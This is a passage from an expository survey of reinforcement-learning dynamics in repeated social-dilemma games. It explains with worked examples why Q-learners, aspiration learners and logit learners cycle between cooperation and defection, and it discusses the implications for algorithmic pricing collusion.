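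rate of change of Q(C) = 0.0475 × [0.95 − Q(C)]

rate of change of Q(D) = 0.0025 × [1.20 − Q(D)]

While both prefer to defect, the two speeds change places and the targets drop:

rate of change of Q(C) = 0.0025 × [0.05 − Q(C)]

rate of change of Q(D) = 0.0475 × [0.30 − Q(D)]

The equations change abruptly at the boundary Q(C) = Q(D), where the greedy action changes. In this model, both agents start with the same estimates, so their estimates always match and they switch greedy actions at the same time.

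The pair's behaviour at the boundary depends on the value q at which the two estimates meet. If q is below 0.314, the equations on both sides push the estimates away from the boundary, so a pair that prefers defection keeps preferring it. If q is between 0.314 and 0.936, the pair crosses the boundary into cooperation. If q is above 0.936, the equations on both sides push the estimates back towards the boundary. Cooperating lets Q(D) overtake Q(C) and defecting brings Q(D) straight back down, so the pair slides along the boundary, switching between cooperation and defection infinitely often.

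In the example the estimates first meet at 0.95, inside the trapping range. To find where the slide ends, let tau be the share of time in which the pair prefers cooperation. At rest, the upward and downward pulls on each estimate must cancel:

tau × 0.95 × (0.95 − q) + (1 − tau) × 0.05 × (0.05 − q) = 0

tau × 0.05 × (1.20 − q) + (1 − tau) × 0.95 × (0.30 − q) = 0

Eliminating tau gives q² − 1.25q + 0.285625 = 0, which has solutions q = 0.301 and q = 0.949. The smaller solution lies where the boundary repels, so the larger one applies, with tau = 0.980. The pair therefore prefers to cooperate 98% of the time, but because the agents also explore, they cooperate in 93% of rounds.

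The paper's own formula gives the same answer. In its version of the game, two players each hold two dollars and can invest them in a shared pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 before the players split it equally. With gamma at 0, the resting value is:

q = 1 + g + √[(g − 1) × (g − 1 − epsilon × g + epsilon² × g/2)]

When g is 1.6, the payoffs are 3.2, 1.6, 3.6 and 2. Subtracting 1.6 from each and dividing the result by 1.6 gives the payoffs in the example. The formula gives q = 3.118, or 0.949 after the same conversion. The paper's separate formula for tau gives 98.0%.

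### The critical exploration rate

The square root in the formula has a real value only if exploration is rare enough. The resting point on the boundary therefore exists only when epsilon is below a critical rate:

epsilon < 1 − √[(2 − g)/g]

The paper's proposition is right, but one sentence in its discussion states it backwards. The critical rate is 0.5 for g = 1.6 and about 0.67 for g = 1.8. Most researchers use far lower rates, 0.1 or less. Gamma does not appear in the condition because it only rescales the estimates.

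*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds a resting point of the same kind in the donation game, where a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. It exists when epsilon is below 1 − √(c/b), which is the same condition with b = g and c = 2 − g. The smaller c is relative to b, the more agents must explore to learn that defecting earns more. In the worked example, c is 0.25 and b is 1.

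The next table repeats the calculation for other exploration rates. In each row, Q(D) starts at what defection earns while both agents prefer it.

| Epsilon | Speed of greedy estimate relative to the other | Rounds until Q(D) first reaches Q(C) | Share of time preferring cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99 to 1 | 2,732 | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 19 to 1 | 512 | 98.0% |
| 0.2 | 9 to 1 | 233 | 95.1% |
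| 0.4 | 4 to 1 | 88 | 81.9% |
| 0.5 | 3 to 1 | 55 | 0% (lasting defection) |

The effect can disappear even when the estimates update at different speeds. With these payoffs, it is already gone at a ratio of 3 to 1. The agents then try cooperation often enough during periods of defection to learn how low its payoff is, so Q(C) doesn't stay high enough to bring them back to cooperating.

The table also implies that agents who explore less should cooperate more. In simulations with a fixed alpha, Xu and Zhao find that they cooperate less for some payoffs, which matters for whether the cycles last.

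### Spontaneous coupling

At the resting point both estimates are 0.949, although defecting always earns 0.25 more than cooperating against the same behaviour. Neither agent has made an arithmetical mistake. The two estimates are averages over different circumstances:

| What both agents prefer | Action played | Share of rounds | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | C (greedy) | 93.1% | 0.95 |
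| Cooperation | D (exploring) | 4.9% | 1.20 |
| Defection | C (exploring) | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| Defection | D (greedy) | 1.9% | 0.30 |

Nearly all of an agent's cooperation happens when the other agent is also cooperating, so the average payoff for cooperating is close to 0.95. More than a quarter of its defections happen when the other agent is defecting, which lowers the average payoff for defecting from 1.20 to the same value, 0.949. The agent's comparison of the two actions is confounded because it doesn't account for the other agent's behaviour, which changes at the same time as its own.

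Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the agents' estimates "spontaneous coupling". It is spontaneous because the agents explore independently and never communicate. Their estimates move together only because each agent's payoff depends on what both of them do.

The coupling fails if the agents explore in very different ways. *Spontaneous coupling of Q-learning algorithms in equilibrium* (Conjeaud, 2023) shows that it disappears if one agent always picks at random, or if one never explores while the other does. An agent that always picks at random doesn't switch to defection when its partner does, so the partner faces a fixed opponent and learns to defect. An agent that never explores stops cooperating for good once its Q(C) falls below the payoff from mutual defection, so it never corrects that estimate.

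Conjeaud also points out that an agent gains by exploring more than its partner as long as the coupling holds, because most of its extra defections occur when the partner is cooperating. But if it explores too much, it destroys the coupling and both agents lose.

The same sequence can occur in games with more than two actions. In another of Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations, two advertisers repeatedly choose which of three search keywords to bid on, one for each advertiser's brand and one neutral. Bidding on all three is the dominant strategy. But in 18 of 50 runs, each advertiser learned to avoid the other's brand keyword, which raised their expected profit from 0.3 to 0.6 per round. Occasionally one advertiser found that the other's keyword was worth bidding on. The other advertiser's profit fell, so it went back to bidding on all three keywords, and both earned less until they split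 the market again.

Whether to call this collusion is partly a matter of definition. Banchio and Mantegazza call it collusion because an outsider could not tell it apart from a cartel that occasionally punishes cheating. Geng and colleagues attribute the resting point to too little exploration and biased estimates. These views are compatible. Customers pay the higher price either way, but the remedy differs from that for a cartel because the agents are not threatening each other and better information would be enough to stop them.

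### When the two agents are not identical

The symmetric model is seriously limited because its two agents always switch at the same instant. The proof therefore doesn't cover the third and most delicate step of the argument, in which one agent defects and the other follows.

Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, had studied the model without this restriction. They also made the learning steps infinitely small, and they classified the behaviour of two Q-learners in every kind of two-player, two-action game. Their prisoner's dilemma pays 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 to a lone defector and 0 to a lone cooperator. Geng and colleagues' formula gives this game a critical exploration rate of about 0.42, and Wunder and colleagues set epsilon to 0.1.

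They found a cycle with four phases, which they named after stages of human conflict:

- In "peaceful cooperation", both agents prefer to cooperate, until exploration makes defection attractive to one of them.
- In "aggressive war", that agent defects, and both of the other agent's estimates fall until neither agent has a clear preference.
- In "domination", the pair alternates between mutual cooperation and defection by one agent alone.
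- In "rebellion", the exploited agent's estimates have fallen so far that it gains by defecting whatever the other does. Both agents then return to cooperation, or else end in lasting mutual defection.

The phases come in a fixed order, but the path through them never repeats exactly. This irregularity comes from the equations themselves, which are chaotic, and not from random exploration, which the model replaces with its average effect. In the version of Banchio and Mantegazza's model without equal starting estimates, the distance between two paths that started almost at the same point grew by 20 orders of magnitude.

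The worked example shows why the motion does not settle. An agent that defects alone earns 1.20 on average, well above the resting value of 0.949. Its experience therefore strengthens its preference for defection, and only a change in the other agent's behaviour can weaken that preference. A small lead by one agent grows, which is why the asymmetric model has no resting point on the boundary.

The collapse in Wunder and colleagues' model also looks different from the one in the four-step argument. Cooperation gives way mostly to one agent exploiting the other, and the path they plot stays out of the region where both agents clearly prefer defection. The agents follow the same rule but earn unequal average payoffs of about 2.75 and 2.45, both far more than the 1 each would get from mutual defection. A different kind of learner, which gradually shifts its probability of cooperating in whichever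 direction raises its payoff, ended in mutual defection in the same game.

The symmetric formula still predicts long-run averages fairly well, though it is a poor guide to what any single collapse looks like. In Banchio and Mantegazza's asymmetric model, each agent's two estimates were almost equal more than 90% of the time, and the share of time their simulated agents preferred cooperation was close to tau.

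Both sets of results also depend on the agents' initial estimates. Wunder and colleagues derive a threshold below which mutual defection is permanent, so agents whose estimates start below it never cycle. The threshold is about 1.21 for their game. For the worked example, their formula gives 0.314, which is also the value at which the boundary begins to repel. Researchers usually avoid permanent defection by setting the initial estimates high, so that agents try every action for a while before settling down, but this also favours cooperation.

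### Removing the difference in speed

If unequal speeds are responsible for the cycle, then making the speeds equal should abolish it. All-action updating does this. In the worked example, defecting would have earned 0.25 more than cooperating in every round, so the estimate gap changes by a simple rule:

new gap = 0.95 × old gap − 0.05 × 0.25

Starting from 0.65, the gap reaches zero after 25 rounds instead of about 512. It continues down to −0.25 and stays there. A positive gamma would not change the gap, because it adds the same amount to both estimates.

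Cooperation collapses because defection has a higher payoff, not because payoff estimates update at unequal speeds. Unequal speeds delay the collapse compared with equal speeds, and then reverse it.

Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that, in their smooth model, an agent learns its dominant strategy if its estimates all change at the same speed, regardless of how many opponents it has or how they learn. The dominant action always has the higher target, so its estimate catches up with the others and cannot fall below them again.

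They use this result to explain earlier simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in which two firms with identical products chose among 100 prices. Firms with chosen-action updating kept their prices above the competitive level, while firms with all-action updating learned to compete. In a simplified version with only two prices, both firms earn 1 if they both charge the high price and 0.625 if they both charge the low one. If one firm undercuts the other, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. With all-action updating and no exploration, the estimates can settle only at 0.625 for the low price and 0 for the high price. Once both firms charge the low price, each can see that the high price would have earned nothing, so its estimate for the high price falls to 0.

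A theorem about infinitely small steps might not hold for real programs, but Xu and Zhao prove that two agents with all-action updating and a fixed alpha end up at the Nash equilibrium from any starting estimates, even with no exploration. This holds for the prisoner's dilemma and for a wider class of pricing games. According to Xu and Zhao, Asker and colleagues had shown that such agents can come to rest only at the equilibrium. The new proof also rules out permanent cycles, which the earlier result alone did not.

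All-action updating does not fully isolate the effect of speed, because it equalises the speeds but also gives the agents information they did not have before. A comparison in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) comes closer, using agents that choose by graded probabilities instead of the epsilon-greedy rule. One model there, FAQL (frequency-adjusted Q-learning), gives larger updates to actions that the agent plays less often, which cancels the difference in speed without revealing the payoffs of actions the agent did not play. In the prisoner's dilemma, this model settles at a single equilibrium after a few hundred steps, whereas ordinary independent Q-learners may end up oscillating, though sometimes only after millions of steps. Together with the proofs for all-action updating, this is strong evidence that unequal speeds are what allow cooperation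 to return.

### Declining cooperation among people

People in laboratory experiments also tend to cooperate less as they gain experience. In a public-goods game, members of a group put money into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among them. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West (2021) found that contributions fell faster in games where players had more influence over their own payoffs. More influence makes it easier to notice that contributing is costly, so Burton-Chellew and West conclude that people learn from their earnings how to do better for themselves, and that altruism poorly explains their early contributions. This resembles how Q-learners slowly discover that defection earns more. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because contributions declined steadily instead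 of cycling, and the comparison does not measure whether people update their estimates of rarely tried actions more slowly.

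## How cooperation returns after a collapse

Although one agent can end cooperation by defecting, a pair that has slid into mutual defection recovers only if both agents switch their greedy action to cooperation at about the same time. Most of what they experience while defecting makes that switch less likely.

### Why one cooperator is not enough

*Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023), an earlier version of *Learned Collusion*, studies two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2.5 and the cooperator earns −0.5. The agents use chosen-action updating and the epsilon-greedy rule, with gamma at 0.95. Compte uses the Q-learning rule given earlier but multiplies each payoff by 1 − gamma, which keeps the estimates on the scale of a single round's payoff.

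Suppose both agents have settled into defection, with Q(D) at 1.00 and Q(C) at 0.95, and that alpha is 0.5. One more round changes their estimate gaps as follows:

| What happens in the round | Agent 1's gap | Agent 2's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the round | −0.0500 | −0.0500 |
| Both defect | −0.0500 | −0.0500 |
| Only agent 1 cooperates | −0.0625 | −0.0875 |
| Both cooperate | 0 | 0 |

When agent 1 tries cooperating alone, it earns −0.5 and lowers its Q(C). Agent 2 earns 2.5 and raises its Q(D), so the gap between its Q(D) and Q(C) widens even more. Both agents end up further from cooperating. Experimenting helps only when both try cooperating in the same round, which is rare. With epsilon at 0.1, exactly one of two defecting agents cooperates in 9.5% of rounds, and both do in 0.25%.

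A small alpha makes recovery even harder because each joint experiment closes less of the gap between Q(C) and Q(D). From the same starting point, Q(C) overtakes Q(D) after two joint experiments if alpha is 0.3 or 0.5, but only after seven if alpha is 0.1. No lone experiment can occur between them. Only one experimental round in 39 is joint, so a run of seven is practically impossible.

With other payoffs, cooperation can restart after a single round in which both agents cooperate by chance. *The resilience of cooperation in a dilemma game*, by Moriyama, Nakase and colleagues, uses payoffs of 4.1 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. The agents have a discount factor (gamma) of 0, a learning rate (alpha) of 0.25 and an exploration rate (epsilon) of 0.1. After a long spell of defection, Q(D) is close to 1 and Q(C) may be close to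 0. If both agents then explore cooperation in the same round, Q(C) rises to about 0.25 × 4.1 = 1.025, just above Q(D). If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 4 or less, one such round would not lift Q(C) above Q(D) from those values.

In 100 runs of 1,000 games, these agents cooperated with each other in 11% of games, compared with the 0.25% that exploration alone would produce between two agents that prefer defection. Spells in which both preferred cooperation lasted 73 games on average, but would have averaged about nine if every lone defection had ended a spell. Cooperation survives most lone defections because Q(C) quickly climbs towards 4.1, while Q(D) starts near 1 and rises only in steps. In one run, an agent came to prefer cooperation at game 665 and went back to preferring defection at game 790, after its sixth lone defection.

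### From disorder back to cooperation

Pairs often recover before they reach a trap. Just after a collapse, the estimates of Compte's agents are still well above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, but below 2, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation then raises both agents' gaps because each receives more than it expects. Mutual defection also raises them, because each agent receives less than it expects and Q(D) falls. If only one agent cooperates, both gaps fall.

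The two gaps therefore move in the same direction in every round, but not always by the same amount. After a lone defection, the cooperator's Q(C) and the defector's Q(D) change by different amounts. One agent's gap then usually crosses zero first, and a disorder phase begins with one agent preferring cooperation and the other defection.

Compte illustrates one such phase by starting agent 1's gap at 0.3 and agent 2's at −0.01. Agent 1 cooperates, agent 2 defects, and both gaps fall until agent 1 also prefers defection. Agent 1's gap is then only slightly negative, while agent 2's is further below zero.

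Next, the difference between the two gaps shrinks. Agent 1's gap stays near zero, so it alternates between the two actions, while agent 2 keeps defecting. Suppose all the estimates are near 1.4. A lone cooperation lowers agent 1's gap almost five times as much as a mutual defection raises it, so the gap stays near zero only if agent 1 cooperates in about 17% of rounds. Agent 2 then earns about 1.26 on average, which is less than its estimate of 1.4, so its Q(D) falls and its gap rises back towards zero.

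Once both gaps are near zero, the agents play an irregular mixture of mutual and lone defections. Compte calls this stretch "attunement". It ends in renewed cooperation if both gaps turn positive in the same round, because both agents then cooperate, earn 2, and come to prefer cooperation more strongly. Depending on chance, this may happen almost at once or take a long time.

A long wait can leave the pair in a defection trap. Among the outcomes the agents now experience, only mutual defection raises the gaps, by lowering Q(D). With alpha at 0.5, a round of mutual defection raises a gap by 0.010 when the estimates are near 1.4, but by only 0.001 when they are near 1.04. A lone cooperation still lowers the cooperator's gap by about 0.04, so the gaps then stay below zero.

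This produces short cycles within a longer one. In a run with alpha at 0.5 and epsilon at 0.1, the pair escaped a trap at round 2120, then alternated between cooperation and disorder until a disorder phase lasted long enough for the estimates to drop below 1. A long stretch of defection followed.

### The chance of leaving a trap

Compte measured how often pairs leave mutual defection in 90 runs of 10,000 rounds for each setting, with every run starting at Q(C) = 0.95 and Q(D) = 1.

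| Epsilon | Left the trap, alpha = 0.3 | Left the trap, alpha = 0.5 | Rounds of mutual cooperation, alpha = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 6% | 27% | 11% |
| 0.075 | 10% | 67% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 92% | 16% |
| 0.15 | 47% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 100% | 7% |

With alpha at 0.1, no pair left the trap at any of these exploration rates. Even when Compte extended the runs to 100,000 rounds with epsilon at 0.1, these pairs did not leave.

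Mutual cooperation was most common at an epsilon of 0.075, although a third of the pairs at that rate never escaped the trap. Pairs that explored more were almost certain to escape but cooperated less. Dividing the last column by the share of pairs that escaped suggests that those pairs cooperated in roughly 41% of rounds at an epsilon of 0.05, 17% at 0.1 and 7% at 0.2. These figures include the time spent in the trap before escaping, which is longest when exploration is rare, so they probably understate the difference in cooperation after escape.

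Whatever helps the agents leave the trap also shortens the cooperation that follows. Frequent exploration makes joint experiments more common in a trap, but it also makes lone defections more common during cooperation, and each lone defection earns a reward of 2.5. A large alpha gives more weight to both a lucky joint experiment and a tempting defection. At 0.5 and 0.1, the setting with a 92% chance of escape, both agents defected in 73% of rounds. The bad start explains little of this, since they still cooperated with each other only about 20% of the time in runs ten times as long.

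The trap can occur with a single learner, and even without a temptation to defect. In another of Compte's examples, a Q-learner faces a fixed program with a cooperative state and an uncooperative one. Each round, the program leaves the cooperative state with probability 1% if the learner cooperates and 5% if it defects. It returns with probability 5%, but only if the learner cooperates. Defecting always yields 1, while cooperating yields 2 in the cooperative state and −0.5 in the uncooperative one. Constant cooperation would yield an average of about 1.58 a round. Starting in the uncooperative state, the learner averaged between 0.88 and 1.05 for every tested combination of alpha (0.1 to 0.5) and epsilon (0.1 to 0.4). It cannot observe the program's state, so the low payoffs that its own defections helped cause reduce its estimate of the value of cooperating.

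The depth of the trap depends on the sucker's payoff. When Compte raised it from −0.5 to 0.5, with alpha at 0.5 and epsilon at 0.1, the average payoff was 1.28 over 10,000 rounds but 1.83 over 100,000. Pairs in that game do escape the trap and then spend most of their time outside it.

Exploration can also help when defection degrades the environment. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which any defection moves both agents to a degraded state where neither earns anything. The paper finds that with weak exploration, agents reach cooperation from only about half of the possible starting strategies. More exploration weakens a strong initial preference for defection. This supports the half of Compte's trade-off in which exploration helps agents leave defection. But a defector in this game soon loses its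 own income too, so exploration may do less damage to cooperation than it does in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

The escapes Compte describes cannot happen in Banchio and Mantegazza's smooth model, where mutual defection is permanent once the estimates are low enough. Each agent in that model updates at its own random times and responds to feedback instantly, so the two agents never experiment at the same time. Real programs learn in steps of a definite size, and a model that averages over those steps removes this route to recovery.

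### Shared luck and private luck

If the main obstacle to recovery is that both agents must switch together, anything that moves their estimates together should help. Compte tested this with random payoffs. Each agent receives either 5 or nothing, and cooperating costs 2.5. The chance of receiving 5 is 20% if nobody cooperates, 50% if one agent does and 90% if both do. The average payoffs are the same as before, except that a lone cooperator now earns 0 on average. Alpha is 0.1, low enough that escapes are hard when payoffs are not random.

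In one version, both agents receive the 5 in the same rounds. A run of bad luck during mutual defection then lowers both agents' Q(D) at once, and they may switch to cooperation together without any joint experiment. In the other version each agent's luck is independent. Compte ran both for 200,000 rounds:

| Epsilon | Mutual cooperation, shared luck | Mutual cooperation, independent luck |
|---|---|---|
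| 0.05 | 48% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 8% |
| 0.15 | 15% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 6% |

Cooperative spells lasted about equally long in both versions, so the difference comes from how long the pairs were stuck in defection. After an unfavourable start, the median time until either agent first preferred cooperation was 17 rounds with independent luck and 23 with shared luck. Agents with independent luck were ready to cooperate sooner, but usually while the other agent was still defecting.

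Shared luck also weakens the trade-off, because pairs no longer need exploration to escape defection. At low exploration rates, they still escape and also cooperate for long spells. A similar alignment may help the population of 10,000 recover.

### A small bias towards cooperation

A designer could also make recovery easier by changing how the agent chooses. In Compte's biased rule, the agent learns as before but cooperates whenever Q(C) + b is greater than Q(D). With b at 0.02, it cooperates even if Q(C) is lower than Q(D), as long as the gap is less than 0.02. The next table shows what happens when only agent 1 has a bias, with alpha at 0.5, epsilon at 0.1 and the original payoffs.

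| Agent 1's bias | Mutual cooperation | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.02 | 39% | 1.38 | 1.41 |
| 0.04 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.56 |
| 0.06 | 53% | 1.40 | 1.66 |
| 0.08 | 19% | 0.50 | 1.89 |

A bias of one step, 0.02, more than doubles mutual cooperation. It makes disorder phases more likely to end in cooperation and shortens the traps that remain. Agent 2 gains more than agent 1, because agent 1 is now exploited more often than it exploits. A designer who cares only about agent 1's earnings would still choose a bias of 0.04, because agent 1 then earns 1.45 rather than 1.16. If both designers reason this way, there are two equilibria. In one, both agents have a bias of 0.04 and cooperate with each other 74% of the time, and in the other, both have a bias of 0.06 and do so 81% of the time.

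The payoff collapse at a bias of 0.08 follows from the update rule. Against an agent that prefers defection, cooperating earns −0.375 on average and defecting earns 1.075, including the effect of the other agent's exploration. The gap between the values of the two actions settles at (1 − gamma) times this payoff difference, or 0.05 × (−1.45) = −0.0725. A bias of 0.06 is slightly too small to cancel this gap, so the agent still defects against a persistent defector. A bias of 0.08 is large enough that the agent goes on cooperating while it is exploited, and it is the lone cooperator in half of all rounds.

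Designers can find a useful bias without understanding why it works. Companies already compare versions of their software by revenue, and a slightly biased version would bring in more. Compte applies the idea to two firms choosing among seven prices. Each firm earns 1.97 if both charge the competitive price and 3.53 if both charge the price that maximizes their combined earnings. With unbiased learners and alpha at 0.1, each firm earned about 2.25, and both charged the lowest price 60% of the time. When each firm chose the bias that was best for itself, each earned about 3.0. The programs do not communicate or track each other's prices, so Compte expects regulators to have trouble detecting the bias.

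The incentive does not hold in every setting. In the prisoner's dilemma with alpha at 0.2, an agent gains almost nothing from being the only biased one. With alpha at 0.1 it gains nothing, although both agents would do much better if both had a bias of 0.06. In the game with the shallow trap, an agent does not gain from a bias over 100,000 rounds because the agents already recover without it. A designer has a clear reason to favour cooperation only where traps greatly reduce payoffs and one agent's leniency is enough to shorten them. Compte also lets designers change only the bias, and a designer who could adjust alpha or epsilon might do better.

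### Learners that react to disappointment

Another family of learners escapes mutual defection much more easily. These agents keep a single aspiration level, a payoff that counts as good enough, instead of an estimate for each action. They tend to repeat an action whose payoff meets that level and abandon one whose payoff doesn't.

In the version by Ray, Karandikar and colleagues (1998), an agent changes its action only if its last payoff fell short of its aspiration, and a larger shortfall makes a change more likely. The aspiration moves towards the payoffs the agent receives and occasionally shifts at random. Ray, Karandikar and colleagues prove that if aspirations adjust slowly enough and random shifts are rare enough, both agents eventually cooperate most of the time.

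Compte explains the contrast with Q-learning by what happens to the agent that exploits a lone cooperator. Suppose it expects 1 from mutual defection, then earns 2.5, and gives the new payoff a weight of 0.1. A Q-learner with gamma at 0 raises Q(D) from 1 to 1.15 and has more reason to defect. An aspiration learner instead raises its aspiration to 1.15. When the other agent goes back to defecting, the payoff of 1 is below that aspiration, so the aspiration learner may try cooperating.

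After cooperation collapses, both agents' aspirations are still close to the payoff for mutual cooperation. Mutual defection therefore gives both agents less than they aspire to in the same round, so both have a reason to switch at the same time. Q-learners have to wait for this to happen. To restore cooperation, however, both agents must also react strongly enough to switch together.

In a 2002 model by Macy and Flache, each agent has a probability of cooperating and adjusts it gradually after each payoff. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, replicated it with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, and with the aspiration level fixed at 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, nearly all pairs had settled on almost certain cooperation after 512 rounds. With a learning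 rate of 1/16, most agents still cooperated with a probability of around 0.37 after more than two million rounds. In theory these slow learners also end up cooperating, but that takes a long run of mutual cooperation, which is extremely unlikely when each success changes their behaviour so little.

Masuda and Nakamura (2018), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, changed the formula so that agents can react more sharply. If r is the payoff and A the aspiration, the strength of the reaction, s, is:

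s = tanh[beta × (r − A)]

The function tanh keeps s between −1 and 1, and beta sets how sensitive s is to the gap between payoff and aspiration. When an agent that was certain to defect receives less than its aspiration, its probability of cooperating rises to the absolute value of s. With beta at 3, an aspiration of 2 and a payoff of 1 for mutual defection, that probability is 0.995, so both agents cooperate in the next round with probability 0.99. Under Macy and Flache's formula, with Masuda and Nakamura's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same shortfall gives each agent a probability of at most 1/3, so both cooperate with probability at most 1/9.

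In Masuda and Nakamura's simulations, cooperation was common when beta was above about 2.7 and aspirations adjusted slowly or at a moderate speed. Pairs could reach it within 100 rounds, and it was fairly robust when agents played the wrong action 10% of the time. If aspirations adjust too quickly, they soon fall to the payoff from mutual defection, which then no longer discourages agents from defecting. If they adjust extremely slowly, the outcome depends on where they started.

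Starting values also matter in a direct comparison with Q-learning. Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, found that aspiration learners usually reached mutual cooperation in a game where Q-learners rarely did. But they started aspirations above the payoff for mutual cooperation and lowered them slowly, so mutual cooperation was often the first outcome that satisfied both agents. This is good evidence that aspiration learners can find cooperation, but weaker evidence that they can recover it after their aspirations have fallen below that payoff.

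Izquierdo and colleagues fixed the aspiration at 0.5, below the payoff for mutual defection, so defection became satisfactory too. Without mistakes, pairs that started with a 0.9 probability of cooperating ended in mutual cooperation about 70% of the time and in mutual defection about 30%. Occasional mistakes favored defection in the long run, because one mistaken defection is enough to disrupt cooperation. When both agents are defecting, one mistaken cooperation disappoints the cooperator and rewards the defector, which strengthens defection in both. As with Compte's Q-learners, the pair escapes mutual defection only if both agents happen to cooperate in the same round.

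## Oscillations among agents that choose by graded probabilities

An epsilon-greedy agent changes its behaviour abruptly when its estimate gap changes sign. Many researchers prefer a smoother choice rule, partly because the choices of monkeys and people in some experiments seem to follow one. Agents with a smooth rule can also oscillate. In some models, random errors in what the agents observe sustain the oscillation, while other models oscillate without any randomness.

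### The logit rule

Under the logit rule (other names are Boltzmann and softmax), a better estimate raises an action's probability gradually. With two actions:

probability of cooperating = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/temperature))

The gap is Q(C) − Q(D), as before. The temperature sets how random the agent's choices are, from almost always greedy when it is very low to random when it is very high.

| Estimate gap | Cooperates, logit with temperature 1 | Cooperates, epsilon-greedy with epsilon 0.1 |
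|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 5% |
| −1 | 26.9% | 5% |
| −0.1 | 47.5% | 5% |
| +0.1 | 52.5% | 95% |
| +1 | 73.1% | 95% |
| +5 | 99.3% | 95% |

A logit agent's behavior hardly changes when the gap crosses zero. The agent also explores less when its preference is stronger. With a gap of +5 it defects about once in 150 rounds, and with a gap of +10 about once in 22,000. The epsilon-greedy agent in the table defects once in 20 rounds in both cases. A logit agent with a firm preference can therefore go a very long time without testing the other action.

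### Two learners and three strategies

The model in Galla (2011), in *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, has two logit learners who choose among three strategies: always cooperate (ALLC), always defect (ALLD) and tit for tat (TFT). Each choice lasts for a game of ten moves. The payoffs per move are 5, 3, 1 and 0.1, and an agent that plays TFT also pays 0.8 per game for the effort of tracking its opponent. The average payoffs per move are:

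| | Other plays ALLC | Other plays ALLD | Other plays TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | 3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| **ALLD** | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| **TFT** | 2.92 | 0.83 | 2.92 |

Against TFT, the best reply is ALLC, which earns the same as TFT but avoids the cost. Against ALLC, the best reply is ALLD. The best reply to ALLD is also ALLD, so a pair of defectors seems likely to keep defecting. But if the other agent plays TFT with probability y and ALLD otherwise, TFT earns 0.83 + 2.09y and ALLD earns 1 + 0.4y, so TFT is better once y exceeds about 10%. If something raises y above that level, the pair can move from ALLD to TFT, then to ALLC, and back to ALLD.

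Each agent keeps a score A(k), its "attraction", for each strategy k. It watches B games, then updates all three scores:

new A(k) = (1 − lambda) × old A(k) + average payoff that k would have earned in those B games

The agent plays strategy k with a probability proportional to e^(beta × A(k)), where A(k) is its score for that strategy and beta sets how strongly it responds to its scores. Lambda is the rate of memory loss, and B is the batch size. This all-action updating leads to lasting defection when the only choices are to cooperate or defect, but it need not do so here, because tit-for-tat (TFT) can earn more than defection. The agents need more information than a simple Q-learner has. They must know which strategy the other agent used, and moves alone don't always reveal this, since TFT and unconditional cooperation (ALLC) make identical moves against a cooperator.

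A strategy that always earns 3 ends up with a score of 3/lambda, so the ratio lambda/beta acts as a temperature. Faster forgetting makes choices more random. If the learning steps are very small and the agents observe each other without error, only this ratio matters:

| Lambda/beta | Long-run behaviour without sampling errors |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | Both agents almost always defect |
| 0.04 | The agents go round a closed loop |
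| 0.1 | The agents spiral in to a resting point that mixes all three strategies |
| Much higher | The agents play almost at random |

In a range between the first two rows, the agents can end up in either lasting defection or a loop, depending on where they start. Galla warns that the exact shape of the loop is hard to compute.

The 10% threshold explains why forgetting undermines defection. Against a defector, TFT earns 0.17 less than ALLD. With a ratio of 0.01, an agent facing a defector plays TFT e^(−17) times as often as ALLD, which is practically never. With a ratio of 0.1, the factor is e^(−1.7), or 0.18, so TFT accounts for about 15% of play. This is above the threshold, so TFT then earns more than defection for both agents. They settle at 31% ALLC, 16% ALLD and 52% TFT.

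Large learning steps can also cause oscillations. If the ratio stays at 0.1 but beta rises above about 1.4, the agents overshoot the resting point and go round a loop even without sampling errors. When beta is 6, the loop is a large triangle.

### How sampling errors keep a rhythm going

With beta at 0.1 and lambda at 0.01, the resting point is stable. After a small disturbance, the pair circles it about once every 227 updates, and each cycle is about 30% as large as the last. With perfect observation, the oscillation would soon die out.

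With a finite B, the agents misjudge each other. If the other agent plays ALLD 16% of the time and B is 10, about one batch in six contains no ALLD, which makes ALLC look safer than it is. The next batch may contain too much ALLD. Each error pushes the pair away from the resting point. The pair starts to spiral back, but new errors arrive before the old disturbance has died out, so the circling never stops. The cycles vary in size but keep roughly the same period.

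This is a noise-sustained oscillation, and its amplitude depends on the sample size B. The sampling error in an observed share of 16% is √(0.16 × 0.84/B), which is 11.6 percentage points when B is 10 and 1.2 when B is 1,000. Close to the resting point, the pair's response is proportional to this error, so the amplitude also scales as 1/√B. Raising B from 10 to 1,000 would therefore shrink a swing of 20 percentage points to 2.

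The closed loop at a ratio of 0.04 does not shrink in this way. In Galla's simulations with large batches, the agents stay close to the loop when memory loss is low and close to the resting point when it is higher.

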